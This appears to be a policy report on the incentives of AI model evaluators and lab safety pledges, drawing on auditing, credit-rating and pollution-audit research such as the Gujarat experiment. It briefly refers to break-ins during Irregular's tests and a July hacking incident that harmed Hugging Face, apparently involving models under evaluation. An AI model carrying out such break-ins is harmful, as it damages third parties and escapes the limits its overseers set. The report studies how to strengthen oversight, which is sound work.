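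An evaluator gains financially from staying silent about problems at a lab when its profit from the lab's future contracts exceeds the chance of exposure multiplied by the loss that exposure would bring. Suppose those contracts are worth $10 million in profit, and the lab would drop the evaluator over a harsh report. If there is a 20% chance that outsiders will discover the silence, and the evaluator would then lose $30 million, the expected loss is $6 million and the evaluator is better off staying silent. If it would lose $100 million, the expected loss is $20 million and it is better off reporting honestly.

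Most of that loss would come from other clients, whose business acts as a "collateral bond" for the auditor's honesty. If all clients are worth the same and all would leave after a scandal, an evaluator with a 20% chance of exposure needs more than five clients for honesty to be more profitable than silence. An evaluator with only one client does better by staying silent unless exposure is certain, because exposure would lose it only the contract that honesty would have lost anyway. DeAngelo therefore expected bigger audit firms to be more independent.

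Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had demonstrated a significant learning curve in auditing and that the link between a firm's size and its ability to discover faults was very vague. But a later test supports the idea that reputation can outweigh dependence on a client. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) examined how audit offices treated their large clients, whose loss would hurt them most. Among companies in financial trouble, larger clients were more likely to get a report casting doubt on their survival, which the study attributes to auditors protecting their reputations.

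This protection depends on clients leaving an auditor who has hidden a fault. A company buys an audit largely to convince investors, so it has little use for an auditor nobody believes. Labs also want to convince the public, but they buy technical help as well. A lab that fears embarrassment may value an evaluator's discretion. Irregular let its customers speak first about the break-ins during its tests, which gave them no obvious reason to leave. If a scandal would not drive the labs away, an evaluator that depends on their fees has much less to lose by keeping quiet. A fault is also less likely to be exposed if it is in an internal model that outsiders never use.

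Refusing fees does not remove the problem, because a nonprofit funded by donations can still lose access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), citing earlier research, notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

The formula also applies to METR, which takes no money from labs, if we replace the value of future contracts with the value of seeing the next unreleased model. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) addresses this dependence on access in its scale of auditor independence. An auditor can get the top grade only if it has enforceable access rights and is appointed and paid by someone other than the company it audits.

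### Shopping for a favourable verdict

A lab that can choose which verdict to publish can get a misleading one even if all its evaluators are honest. If each of three evaluators has an independent 30% chance of mistakenly passing an unsafe model, the chance that all three fail it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. The lab therefore has about a 66% chance of getting at least one pass to publish. With five evaluators, that chance rises to about 83%.

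The published verdict can badly mislead readers. The table is based on the assumptions that half of all models are unsafe and that each evaluator passes a safe model 90% of the time.

| What the lab publishes | Unsafe models that get this result | Safe models that get this result | Chance that a model with this result is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pass from the only evaluator it hired | 30% | 90% | 25% |
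| One pass, chosen from three verdicts | 66% | 99.9% | 40% |
| Three passes, when it must publish every verdict | 3% | 73% | 4% |

In the last two rows, the lab hires the same three evaluators, and they run the same tests. The results differ so much only because the lab can hide failures in one case and has to publish them in the other.

This problem arose in credit ratings long before it did in AI evaluations. A company selling an investment pays an agency to rate the investment's risk of default. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models this process. The agency sets a fee, studies the investment and shows the seller its proposed rating. The seller pays only if it wants the agency to publish the rating. Investors see the rating the seller bought, and some take it at face value.

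An agency in this model inflates its rating when the fee is larger than what it expects to lose from damage to its reputation. DeAngelo's auditor makes much the same comparison. Bolton and colleagues found that agencies are more likely to inflate ratings for large or repeat customers, and during booms, when more investors are trusting and failures are less likely to expose the agencies.

Shopping for ratings does damage even when the agencies are honest. Bolton and colleagues found that two honest agencies can leave the market worse off than one, because the seller has more chances to hide a bad rating and overcharge trusting investors. Two honest agencies are better than one that inflates, and they work best if the seller has to buy both ratings, because the second then adds information. An earlier model by Skreta and Veldkamp, which also assumed honest agencies, showed that sellers can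 shop more easily when the information is less precise. AI evaluations can be very imprecise, as METR's halved estimate for GPT-5.4 showed.

Shopping for ratings works only if readers overlook the missing ones. If all investors were sophisticated, they would treat an unpublished rating as a bad sign, and the seller would gain nothing by hiding it. The public can rarely make that inference about AI labs because it doesn't know which evaluators a lab has approached. OpenAI's 2025 contracts fit the model quite well because they let the company refuse to approve a publication and kept their own terms confidential. The November 2026 agreements fit it less well because OpenAI named the evaluators in advance and they have promised reports, so people would notice if one didn't appear.

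A lab may also have too little time to collect several opinions, because some evaluators get less than a week before a release. It could more easily shop for a favorable opinion earlier, by inviting evaluators it expects to be lenient or by leaving an awkward question out of their scope. No public evidence shows that a lab has hidden a failing verdict, though a lab that hid one successfully would leave little evidence.

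The assumption that evaluators make independent mistakes is also doubtful. *Who Audits Whom* warns that an AI auditor is likely to share the blind spots of the system it examines if both run on the same underlying model. Human evaluators who have AI agents do their reading, as METR's team did after the Hugging Face incident, could have a similar problem. If three evaluators always made the same mistakes, the lab would gain nothing by shopping around, and an unsafe model would still pass 30% of the time. But three passes would be no better evidence of safety than one, and the 4% in the table would rise to 25%.

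### A pledge between two rivals

Whether labs keep their promises to the public depends partly on what they expect their rivals to do. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) uses a simple model of this in which two developers share a market in proportion to their speed. A careful developer pays for precautions and moves more slowly. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) adds a risk that a careless developer will lose everything it has earned.

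Suppose two labs share a market worth $12 billion a year and have pledged to take precautions. Precautions cost a lab $1 billion. A lab that secretly skips them works twice as fast, but has a 25% chance of an accident that wipes out its earnings for the year. The table shows average earnings in billions of dollars, with Lab A's first.

| | Lab B keeps the pledge | Lab B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A keeps the pledge | 5, 5 | 3, 6 |
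| Lab A breaks it | 6, 3 | 4.5, 4.5 |

If Lab B keeps the pledge, Lab A earns $6 billion by breaking it and $5 billion by keeping it. If Lab B breaks the pledge, Lab A earns $4.5 billion by breaking it too and $3 billion by keeping it. Each lab therefore earns more by breaking the pledge, whatever the other does, but when both break it, they earn less than if both had kept it. The public does even worse, because the chance of at least one accident is now about 44%. The table doesn't count the harm to anyone outside the labs.

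This result depends most on how much of the harm the labs expect to suffer themselves. If the chance of losing a year's earnings were 40%, a lab would earn more by keeping the pledge than by breaking it, but only if its rival kept it too. Reassuring each lab that the other would keep the pledge would then matter more than threatening punishment. Above 50%, a lab would take precautions even if its rival took none. Below about 17%, both labs would earn more if they agreed to drop the precautions.

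Altman says OpenAI would slow down alongside its rivals, and Anthropic promises to delay if all its close rivals are careful. Both positions are something like the 40% case. But the known harm from July's hacking fell largely on Hugging Face, and a lab that expects others to bear most of the damage is in a situation closer to the game in the table.

Fear of a rival can also make a lab less careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a model by Armstrong and colleagues in which several firms race to build very powerful AI. Each cuts back on safety to improve its chance of winning, which encourages the others to do the same. If the losers got as much as the winner, the firms would care only about the race ending safely. Jacob Coxon thought people at Anthropic felt compelled to race in case someone less careful won. That motive is honourable, but it makes losing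 seem worse, which gives the lab a stronger reason to cut back on safety.

### What could make the pledge hold

In the original table, a lab gains at most $1.5 billion by breaking the pledge. If an inspector had a 50% chance of catching it, a fine of more than $3 billion would be enough to make breaking the pledge unprofitable on average. With a 10% chance, the fine would have to be more than $15 billion. A government that can't see inside a training run would therefore need much larger fines than one that can inspect it well.

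Inspection might work even without fines. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which outsiders may discover that a developer was careless, in which case nobody adopts its product and it earns nothing. In our example, if Lab B keeps the pledge, a chance of discovery just over one in six is enough to make Lab A keep it too. But this requires customers to leave, and they have less reason to abandon a useful model because its maker took risks with someone else's servers than to abandon a product that might harm them.

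A lab can also avoid punishment by refusing to promise anything. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) includes this choice. In its model, a pledge takes effect only if both developers agree to it. If one developer then breaks the pledge, either the other developer punishes the violator, slowing itself down in the process, or an outside institution such as the European Union does. A developer that never made the pledge can cut corners without penalty.

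Enforcement therefore gives labs a reason to promise less. One possible example is OpenAI's omission of the halt at the "Critical" level from its enforceable framework.

Labs may also keep a promise because they will compete again. Suppose they face the choice in the table every year, and each keeps the pledge until the other breaks it, then skips precautions from then on. A lab that breaks the pledge earns $1 billion more in the first year than it would have if both had kept it, and half a billion less in every later year. The pledge can hold if both labs expect more than two further years of competition.

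This deterrent only works if the rival notices the cheating. A lab that could cheat in secret for two years would gain $2 billion, so only more than four years of later losses would deter it. Labs can hide what they do in training and internal use for months. An embedded evaluator could therefore help keep labs to a pledge, even without the power to stop a training run, provided it could tell the rival about a breach.

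Repeated dealings also do little to keep labs to their promises if one lab can win for good. A lab that believes its next model will build even better successors and leave everyone else behind needn't worry about what its rivals will do next year. It would then have the strongest reason to break its promise just when its models were most dangerous. Labs that expect to compete for customers for decades have more to lose by breaking a promise.

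### The threat of regulation

Companies may also restrain themselves voluntarily to head off a new law that would be worse for them. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this behaviour. The model relies on consumers finding it costly to campaign for such a law.

Suppose consumers would gain $100 million from a law but would have to spend $60 million to get it passed. They would campaign for it, because they would be $40 million better off. If the company first takes voluntary measures worth $50 million to them, the law would add only another $50 million, which is less than the campaign would cost. Consumers end up with $50 million instead of $40 million, and the company avoids a stricter law. An earlier version of *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* gives conditions under which both sides benefit in this way, once we count the cost of influencing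 policy.

The company has no reason to offer more than it must, which in this example is a little over $40 million. If a campaign cost $90 million, a little over $10 million would be enough, and if it cost more than $100 million, the company could do nothing. A weaker threat produces weaker voluntary action. Maxwell and colleagues also found some support for this in data on toxic chemicals, where a stronger threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, led companies to release less.

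Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, is less hopeful about agreements in which a government offers companies publicity and modest help for meeting its goals. He argues that governments may use these weak tools because political opposition has already blocked stronger ones. A voluntary agreement may then be a sign that companies have little to fear. The White House accord of September 2026 looks more like this kind of agreement, since it gave the labs a public signing with the president and no penalty for breaking their commitments.

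The threat of legislation has been more serious in the states. California and New York passed laws on frontier AI even though the leading labs already had safety frameworks, so voluntary action did not prevent legislation, though it may have made the laws milder. California's SB 53, for instance, requires the labs to follow safety frameworks but lets them write the frameworks themselves.

The threat of a law makes labs safer only if the public can tell whether the voluntary measures work. Outsiders can compare a factory's chemical releases from year to year, but they know much less about a lab's safeguards during training. A lab could therefore head off a law with a promise that people believe and then fail to keep it. Labs also have other reasons to act voluntarily. Lyon mentions in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* that companies may cut pollution because doing so also cuts their costs. Similarly,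 a lab has reason to improve its security even if no law is likely, because better security protects its most valuable property.

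## Experiments on auditors chosen and paid by the audited firm

Economic models predict that an auditor will sometimes gain more by pleasing the client than by reporting truthfully. Researchers can test this by changing who chooses and pays the auditor and checking whether the reports change. The most informative test involved factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### How Gujarat's factories bought their audits

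Gujarat's High Court created the state's audit system in 1996 because government inspections were failing to control pollution. Each year, factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire and pay an outside auditor. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution in the air and wastewater, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator.

According to *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the regulator, the auditors and the factories all said that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. The regulator had to recertify auditors every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

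Factories reported paying about $480 for an audit on average, but the full set of measurements would have cost around $800 at a textile factory, the most common kind in the study. Many auditors were therefore probably skipping some measurements, which they wouldn't need if they had already agreed on the result with the client.

### The four reforms

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a reformed system. They studied all 473 factories in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to hire a private audit firm. They randomly assigned about half to the reformed system for 2009 and 2010 and left the rest in the ordinary one.

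| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, about $480 on average | A central pool, at a fixed $900 in the first year |
| Who checked the auditor's work | The regulator, very little | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20% of the measurements |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, $700 to $1,050 per audit, depending on accuracy |

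With random assignment, a factory could no longer choose a lenient auditor, and an auditor could not win the next contract by being lenient. The fixed fee covered the average cost of an audit and left a small profit.

Staff from the colleges made the repeat measurements unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew that a repeat visit might happen but not when. In the second year, the researchers compared each auditor's figures with the colleges' and paid the most accurate half of the auditors the highest rate.

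Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also measured pollution at some factories in the ordinary system. The auditors there had received no warning, so the researchers could see how honestly they reported when they expected nobody to check.

### How the reports and the pollution changed

Under the ordinary system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The pattern was clearest for particles in factory smoke. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors put 73% of factories between 75% and 100% of the limit, which was low enough to be legal but not so low as to look suspicious. The colleges found only 19% of factories in that range.

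The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Auditors still misreported some readings, placing 39% of factories just below the limit for smoke particles when the colleges found 14% there.

Nine audit firms worked in both systems at the same time in the first year, and 15 did in the second. These firms also reported more violations at the factories in the reformed system. This is strong evidence that the terms of the work mattered, because better firms joining the reformed system can't explain the result.

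Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the reformed system. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between factories. The drop was larger than it sounds because this variation was so wide. For one common measure of organic pollution in water, a standard deviation was nearly seven times the legal limit.

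This result is less secure than the one on honest reporting because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the ordinary system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the reduction in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

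The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed either, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions. They had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator threatened to close a factory or ordered its electricity cut off in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Factories slightly over the limit had little reason to spend money on cleaning up.

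Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reforms cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth about $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive. They also measured the effects over only two years. Over a longer period, the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors they were checking.

### Which reform made the difference

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the individual reforms, because every factory in the reformed system got all of them. The sample was too small to test each one separately, and some would probably have failed alone. For example, factories that still chose their auditors could have kept looking for lenient ones, even if the central pool paid the fee. Auditors who were paid more without checks on their work could have kept the extra money or passed some of it back to the client.

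The bonus for accuracy began only in the second year. The pollution that auditors reported in the reformed system fell through the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. This suggests that the bonus mattered, but something else could have changed at the same time.

There is weaker evidence that the repeat measurements also mattered. After the colleges had checked an audit firm's work at a factory in the ordinary system, the firm's reports on other factories in that system became more accurate, presumably because it realised those might be checked too.

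A government that copied only the cheapest part of the package would therefore have little basis for expecting the same results.

### More inspections by the regulator

At the same time, the same team tested a simpler idea, having the regulator inspect factories more often. Factories neither chose nor paid these inspectors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) report in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that they doubled the inspection rate, assigning the extra visits at random, and that factories became only slightly more likely to obey the limits.

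According to the 2014 draft of *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, factories in the group with extra inspections were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and to be cited for breaking the rules. But the regulator was no more likely to find the extreme polluters, whose emissions were at least five times the limit.

The regulator was already good at choosing which factories to inspect. When left to choose, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Using a model based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that visits the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. This estimate comes from a simulation, so it is less certain than the measured effect of the extra inspections.

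Assigning auditors at random stopped factories from choosing a friendly one, but picking factories at random for another visit sent inspectors to places where they had little to find.

In AI, more outside tests may achieve little if the evaluators can't look where they expect trouble. For example, more time would not have helped the Hugging Face investigators trace the earlier warning signs, because OpenAI had let them examine only what happened during a single week in July.

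### Do people believe their own biased judgements?

Many auditors in Gujarat probably knew their figures were false, since they had not taken the measurements. An accountant or an AI evaluator is more likely to face a question with no obvious answer. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments on whether people in that position know they are favouring a client.

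The first experiment involved 139 professional auditors from one of the four biggest American accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. The researchers told half the auditors that the company had hired them and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. Those assigned to the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time.

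The effect is modest, but nobody stood to earn anything from the imaginary client. The auditors also had reasons to be unusually careful, because they had recently joined from Arthur Andersen, a firm that closed after a criminal conviction, and had signed a consent form that mentioned auditor independence and bias.

In the second experiment, 112 people from universities and the surrounding area worked in groups of four. Each group had a buyer and a seller of a fictional company, and an adviser for each. All four read the same information. The advisers helped their clients prepare to bargain, then gave the researchers a private estimate of the company's value. The researchers asked them to be as impartial as possible and promised $3 to any adviser whose estimate was within $3 million of a value set by eight professors of accounting and finance.

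The professors had valued the company at $14 million. The sellers' advisers privately put it at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Both groups of advisers had a financial reason to make these private estimates accurate and none to favour their clients, so they had probably come to believe what they had argued.

The advisers knew that their role had influenced them but underestimated how much. When Moore and colleagues asked them to estimate the effect in dollars, the two sides' average answers added up to only about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap between them.

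The researchers also varied how they paid the advisers. Some got a fixed fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some depended on their client for future business. These differences had no significant effect on the private estimates, although an experiment with only 56 advisers could have missed a moderate effect.

Only 17% of the advisers who hoped for future business endorsed their client's own valuation unchanged, compared with about half of the other advisers. This doesn't show that those hoping for future business were more independent, because when they suggested a different figure, they usually told the client to ask for an even better price.

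In the third experiment, which had another 112 participants, all the advisers were paid a fixed fee but differed in how well they knew their clients. Some never met them, some sat beside them and exchanged only paperwork, and some first chatted with them about their home towns and hobbies. Advisers to sellers again gave higher private valuations, averaging $16.5 million compared with $11.3 million for buyers' advisers. Getting to know the client made no significant difference. Advisers were also overconfident, as 57% bet that they had come within $1.5 million of the professors' figure but only 25% had.

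The second and third experiments probably exaggerate how serious the problem is among auditors. The advisers' job was to help one side bargain, while an auditor is supposed to be neutral from the start. The $3 prize may also have been too small to make people think hard. The task in the first experiment was closer to an evaluator's work, and the effect was smaller.

An earlier theory, "moral seduction", could explain all three results. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue that conflicts of interest gradually compromise professionals, who often don't realise how far it has gone. If this is right, an evaluator's sincere statement that a lab's money has not influenced it is weak evidence, because a biased evaluator could be just as sincere.

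Some researchers have argued that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client. Duflo and colleagues treat Gujarat as a test of that claim, and their results show that better incentives can make reports more honest. But it is easier to stop auditors from inventing measurements than to correct a judgement they believe. An auditor who knows the figures are false has more to fear from a repeat measurement than one who expects the second team to agree.

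### Who the auditor works for

If people adopt the views of whoever they work for, it might help if someone other than the company's managers hired the auditor. *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?* (Mayhew and Pike, 2004) tested this in a simple laboratory market. In a similar market, described in *The Impact of Consulting Services on Audit Quality*, participants playing managers produce assets, sell them to buyers, and hire auditors to verify what they report about the assets' value.

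Mayhew and Pike varied whether managers or investors could hire and fire the auditor, and measured how often auditors violated their independence. The results suggest that violations were less common when investors had this power.

AI labs have no obvious equivalent of these investors. A lab's shareholders want to know about dangers that could hurt the company, but other people may suffer most of the harm. Even if shareholders chose the evaluator, it might go easy on a risk that fell mainly on the public.

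A later experiment, reported in *Realigning Auditors' Accountability* (Mayhew, Obermire and Hurley, 2018), compared auditors hired by managers with auditors hired at random by an independent third party and told that they were working on the investors' behalf. The second group did significantly better audits. Quality rose further when the third party considered auditors' past accuracy when hiring.

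These results fit those from Gujarat, where the researchers also took the choice of auditor away from the client and later rewarded accuracy. But the asset experiment changed both who hired the auditor and whom the auditor was told to serve, so it does not show which mattered more. Rewarding accuracy was also easy in that experiment because the researchers knew each asset's true value.

### From factory smoke to AI models

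Other fields have already drawn on the Gujarat experiment. For example, *The PCAOB as Third Party Payer* (CPA Journal, 2019) used it in discussing whether to have the US audit regulator pay public companies' auditors. Duflo and colleagues think their findings are probably relevant elsewhere, but warn that they may not apply to other industries or countries.

The repeat measurements would be the hardest part to copy for AI. The limit for smoke particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and the second team used the same equipment and procedures as the first, so a large gap between the two readings cast doubt on the auditor's. AI evaluators have no agreed measure of how safe a model is, and two honest evaluators can reach different results, so a gap between them would not show that either had been lenient.

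A bonus for accuracy could even do harm under these conditions. If the scheme paid evaluators for agreeing with a second team, they would have a reason to guess what that team would say and leave out unusual concerns, because the first evaluator to report a new danger would lose money.

Auditors can check some questions about a lab much as they check a factory's smoke. For example, a second team could check OpenAI's alert records against its rule on pausing work, and should reach the same answer as the first team. Random checks are therefore more promising for auditing whether a lab followed its own procedures than for judging whether a model is dangerous.

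Random assignment also needs a large pool of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the experiment's first year, and more wanted to join the reformed system than it could use. AI has only a handful of evaluators, with different skills, so a lottery might send a specialist in biological weapons to test whether a model deceives its developers. If the second team has to come from the same small group as the first, it may also share the first team's assumptions.

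Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year when an auditor has to invest a lot in understanding a client. Evaluators need time to learn an AI lab's systems, and a longer assignment would improve their work. It would also give them and the lab's staff more time to become close.

The biggest obstacle to expecting a similar improvement at AI labs may be that Gujarat's regulator could shut factories down, and did act against the worst polluters. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the factories had their water or electricity cut off at least once. No authority routinely punishes AI labs for what evaluators discover during a training run. More honest reports might embarrass a lab or persuade its managers to act, but the Gujarat experiment gives little reason to expect much change from companies that think a bad report will have no consequences for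 them.

Similar reforms could also improve honesty less among AI evaluators. The Gujarat reforms worked against auditors who were inventing figures on a large scale, and there is no evidence that AI evaluators do this. They are more likely to be mildly biased in their judgement, which is closer to what Moore and colleagues found. Changing who pays may still reduce that bias, but the 80% reduction in Gujarat is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

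It is unclear whether anyone has run a comparable experiment on AI evaluators. Irregular and Britain's AI Security Institute reported similar incidents in quite different ways. The contrast is useful, but nobody assigned them to their clients at random. A field experiment on the scale of Gujarat's would be hard to arrange with so few labs.

Researchers could more easily run a laboratory version. They might plant hidden faults in models and give those models to evaluators, which would avoid the problem of having no agreed measure. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper that proposes something similar, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it.

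Researchers could test which conflict of interest matters most by having the developer choose the evaluator in some cases, pay the evaluator in others, and do both or neither in the rest. Pensamiento and Valdés take this approach in *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, an experiment on audits of how responsibly suppliers behave. Researchers could also plant faults in the model, count how many each group of evaluators reported, and ask the evaluators privately what they thought of the model, with a reward for being right. If evaluators paid by the developer left a fault out of their public report but described it privately, they would be hiding it. If they missed it in private as well, the payment might have biased their judgement without their knowing.

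## Evidence from self-regulation, ratings and whistleblowing in other industries

Experiments like the one in Gujarat are rare, so most evidence on industry promises, paid inspectors and staff reports comes from ordinary company records, which can cover thousands of factories over many years. But nobody assigned companies to groups at random, so a difference between those that joined a code and those that didn't may have existed before the code began.

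### A voluntary code for chemical plants

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable view of the chemical industry, down from 30% a decade earlier. Polls found that most people did not distinguish one company from another, so careful companies were suffering because of careless ones. Nash studied the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that such codes emerge in industries that the public and government distrust or consider inherently unsafe.

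The industry's main trade association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt. It listed over 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but it could do that by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and nobody outside the company had to check. One of the association's board members described its enforcement as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had never expelled a member for falling short.

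King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the code made members cleaner. They used a federal register of the toxic chemical releases that factories must report. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, so they could see how members behaved before the code existed. They gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production.

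Companies that joined polluted more than similar companies that didn't, which need not be a bad sign, because they had the most to learn. But from 1990 members improved more slowly than non-members. In one estimate, after the code began, the annual rate at which companies cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by under two points among members.

None of the tests gave any sign that members improved faster, but it is less certain that membership slowed them down. When King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies, the gap in emissions relative to similar plants was no longer statistically significant. This was partly because the method could estimate the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier than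 they were relative to other companies. The data also left out accidents and workers' safety, which the code covered.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Lenox attributed this progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King and Lenox also suggest the code may have helped indirectly, by drawing attention to the companies that had not signed it.

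A code can even make a careless company harder to spot, because all the members appear to be doing the same thing. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen", and it works only while outsiders cannot measure what each company does. King and Lenox could measure this using the federal register. If they had instead scored chemical companies on how many of the 100 practices they had adopted, as Wang and colleagues scored AI companies on the White House commitments, members would probably have scored well above non-members. AI has no public register of dangerous behaviour during training that could show whether the companies with the best scores have safer models.

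By 2002 the chemical industry had changed its programme and was citing a new management system and a mandatory security programme with outside verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that his work with Lenox was credited in a federal report with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. He also says that effective programmes use the threat of regulation or the power of campaign groups to discipline members, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. The disappointing results therefore apply to the code as it worked in the early 1990s, when it most resembled a lab's safety framework because each company set its own targets and largely judged its own progress.

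### Factory audits and who pays for them

Clothing and electronics brands often hire private auditors to inspect their suppliers' factories for child labour, illegal pay, blocked fire exits and similar violations. These auditors can miss a great deal. In 2012 auditors certified a factory in Pakistan as meeting a respected standard for working conditions, and a few weeks later a fire there killed hundreds of workers. Locked emergency exits and barred windows had trapped some of them inside.

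Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, examined 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, conducted by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. They compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories, such as size or industry, could not explain the results. They also controlled for the number of previous audits, since factories tend to fix problems between visits.

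| Feature of the audit | Change in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, not the brand | 0.6 fewer |
| The team included someone who had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The team was all women, not all men | 0.35 more |
| The best-trained member had taken one more training course | 0.14 more |
| The visit was unannounced | 0.2 more, but this could be chance |

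Auditors recorded about 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid. The fall in false reports in Gujarat was much larger, but the two studies measured different things. The brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so most factories had little chance to look for a lenient auditor. The 8% may therefore be close to the effect of payment alone, which the Gujarat experiment could not isolate. If so, a lab's power to choose its evaluator may matter more than who pays the fee.

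The study can't prove this, because Short and colleagues counted the violations that auditors recorded and had no independent record of the real ones. A factory might also have prepared better for an audit it was paying for. The auditing company told the researchers that brands didn't use a factory's record to decide who paid, but who paid wasn't assigned at random either, and the researchers call for randomised experiments.

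The result for returning auditors may also apply to evaluators like METR, which has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. A returning auditor may recheck the problems they found last time and miss new ones, or become too friendly with managers. But auditors with more experience in the job recorded more violations, although the gain shrank as experience grew. Short and colleagues recommend rotating individual auditors, which would suit AI better than rotating whole organisations. There are too few evaluators for a lab to replace METR every few years, but METR could send different people.

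### Bond ratings before and after 1974

American credit rating agencies used to earn their money from investors who wanted to know how risky a company's bonds were. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For the four years in between, both agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P.

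Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's for the same bonds. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in the bond market can't easily explain this, because it should have raised Moody's ratings as well.

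S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the increase lowered the interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, a modest saving for an issuer of $51,000 a year in 1974, or about $222,000 in 2010 money.

The comparison is clean, but it involves only one switch by one agency. It also shows that ratings became more generous, which doesn't mean they became less accurate. Bonsall re-examined the change in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) and reached a much more favourable conclusion. When issuers paid, they had a contract with the agency and more reason to share private information. Bonsall found that the higher ratings predicted higher profits later, and that agencies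 paid by issuers came to predict default better and earlier than those paid by investors.

Both explanations could be partly right. Better information should lower some ratings as well as raise others, unless agencies had been too cautious when they knew less. Ratings rose only where the conflict of interest was greatest, which suggests some favouritism, but weaker companies may also have had the most to gain from disclosing more to the agencies.

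An AI evaluator faces a similar trade-off, because it needs a lab's cooperation to learn how the lab trained a model. If a reform stopped the lab from paying the evaluator but also made the lab unwilling to share information, the evaluator could become more independent but less accurate.

Issuer-paid ratings have also failed badly. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* notes that critics often cite Enron, WorldCom and Lehman Brothers, which the three leading agencies still rated safe enough for cautious investors days before they went bankrupt. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl blames the 2008 financial crisis partly on banks that took their business to a more compliant agency whenever one refused a top rating, much as the shopping model predicts.

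### Enron and its auditor

Enron's collapse in 2001 did the most to change the law on auditing. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions of dollars from Enron for consulting. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which limited the other services an auditor may sell to a company it audits. The act also required public companies to set up a confidential channel for employees to raise concerns about accounting.

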